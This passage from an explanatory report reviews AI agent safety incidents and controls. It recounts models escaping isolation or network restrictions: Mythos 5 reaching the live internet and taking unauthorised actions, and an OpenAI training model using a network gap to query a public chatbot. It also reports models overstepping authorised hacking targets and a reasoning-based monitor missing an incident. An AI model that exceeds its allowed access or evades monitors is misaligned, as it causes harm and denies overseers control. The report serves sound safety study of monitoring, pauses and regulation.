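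The best evidence for the later view comes from experiments with the Mythos 5 record. Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, then let the model continue. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to judge that tool results came from real systems when they saw single results without the rest of the run. The model could evidently recognise signs that the systems were real, so the false statement in its prompt doesn't fully explain what it did.

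These runs also tested the oversight methods described above. The first search of the records missed some runs that had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of it, such as public internet addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged records. That search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the automatic reviewer from Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that judged the models partly by their written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

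Anthropic believes isolating the environment as intended would have prevented all four incidents. But full isolation isn't always possible, because some tests and many real jobs need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from the UK AI Security Institute's testing in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

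### OpenAI's pause in September

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restricted internet access in its research systems and expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under a procedure the company announced in August, automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run.

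On September 20, an OpenAI model in training got around its internet restrictions, according to the company's account in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The model had to identify a person from biographical clues, using a search tool and a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the model tried other routes and found a gap in the network controls, which it used to send questions to a public chatbot.

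The monitoring produced an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and did so about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said its safety case, the argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. The training already penalised this kind of behaviour, but that didn't prevent it.

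According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the pause ended on October 1, and a central system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This shortens the time between the order and the halt, but in September most of the delay came before anyone gave the order.

Several of these incidents began when the intended approach failed, as over-privileged choices often do in ToolPrivBench. Opus 4.7 and the research model couldn't reach their targets, and OpenAI's model got useless search results. A handful of incidents can't establish a cause, and people notice successful escapes more than uneventful failures. Still, a test in which every tool works would probably miss this behaviour. Anthropic has since added to its tests a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted area.

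### Staying within an authorised target

OpenAI built a similar test after the Hugging Face incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and that GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

This is a large improvement, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, so Astra may still overstep occasionally. The announcement also doesn't specify whether Astra, like Sol, ran without production safeguards.

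In Anthropic's simulation of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems. Good scores may not carry over to real systems either, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

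Tests written for short tasks can also miss problems that arise in long ones. OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods, and observed unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not revealed. It paused access, built new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. OpenAI could do this because it had restricted and monitored the model's use from the start.

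### What the rules require

The main laws on advanced AI apply to the companies that develop the models. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a code of practice explains how developers can meet them.

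OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public account of how it follows the California law and the EU code. It covers risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Tool access affects such risks even where a rule doesn't mention tools, because a command line lets a model carry out an attack instead of only describing it.

The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models that it uses internally, where the concern is that they might evade oversight. The September incident happened during training, before either stage.

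Rules of this kind also leave many decisions to other people. The company that connects a model to its payment system decides which tools to offer, what needs approval and what to log. The Model Context Protocol advises that a person be able to refuse any call, but this advice isn't binding. AISI suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate consequential actions, such as large transfers or legal registrations. It developed its count of payment tools in a trial with the UK's financial authorities, who could use such counts to learn, before harm occurs, where planners are gaining new powers.

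### What restriction costs

Every control described here can prevent useful work. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's safety checks sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including work to defend computer systems. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but when developers use the API, the task stops. OpenAI also reports that securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays". After the July incident, it had to examine its workloads one by one before deciding how they could safely run.

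Strict isolation can also make tests less informative, because a model that will work on the live internet may behave differently when tested on a stored copy. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk.

The ToolPrivBench results suggest that the effect on task completion depends heavily on the kind of restriction. Adding labels and the least-power instruction together lowered the share of tasks completed (by any means) by about 5 percentage points on Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. The instruction alone raised it by 6.8 points on GPT-5.2 and 19.3 on DeepSeek, because it encouraged the models to retry. A rule about what to do after a failure can therefore make a planner both safer and more useful, at least when the failure is temporary.

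Developers can also reduce the delay that oversight causes by restricting actions according to how much harm they could do and how hard they are to reverse. A planner loses little speed if it can freely read project files and edit copies of them, and has to ask only before it deletes an original. This works less well for secrets, because reading a password can be as harmful as changing one, and nobody can undo a disclosure.

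Some restrictions stop working because they create too much work for users. The people who turned off approval requests to avoid answering hundreds of them had less protection than a few well-chosen requests would have given them. Developers should therefore measure how many harmful calls a control blocks in tests, and also how often people switch it off or approve requests within a second or two.
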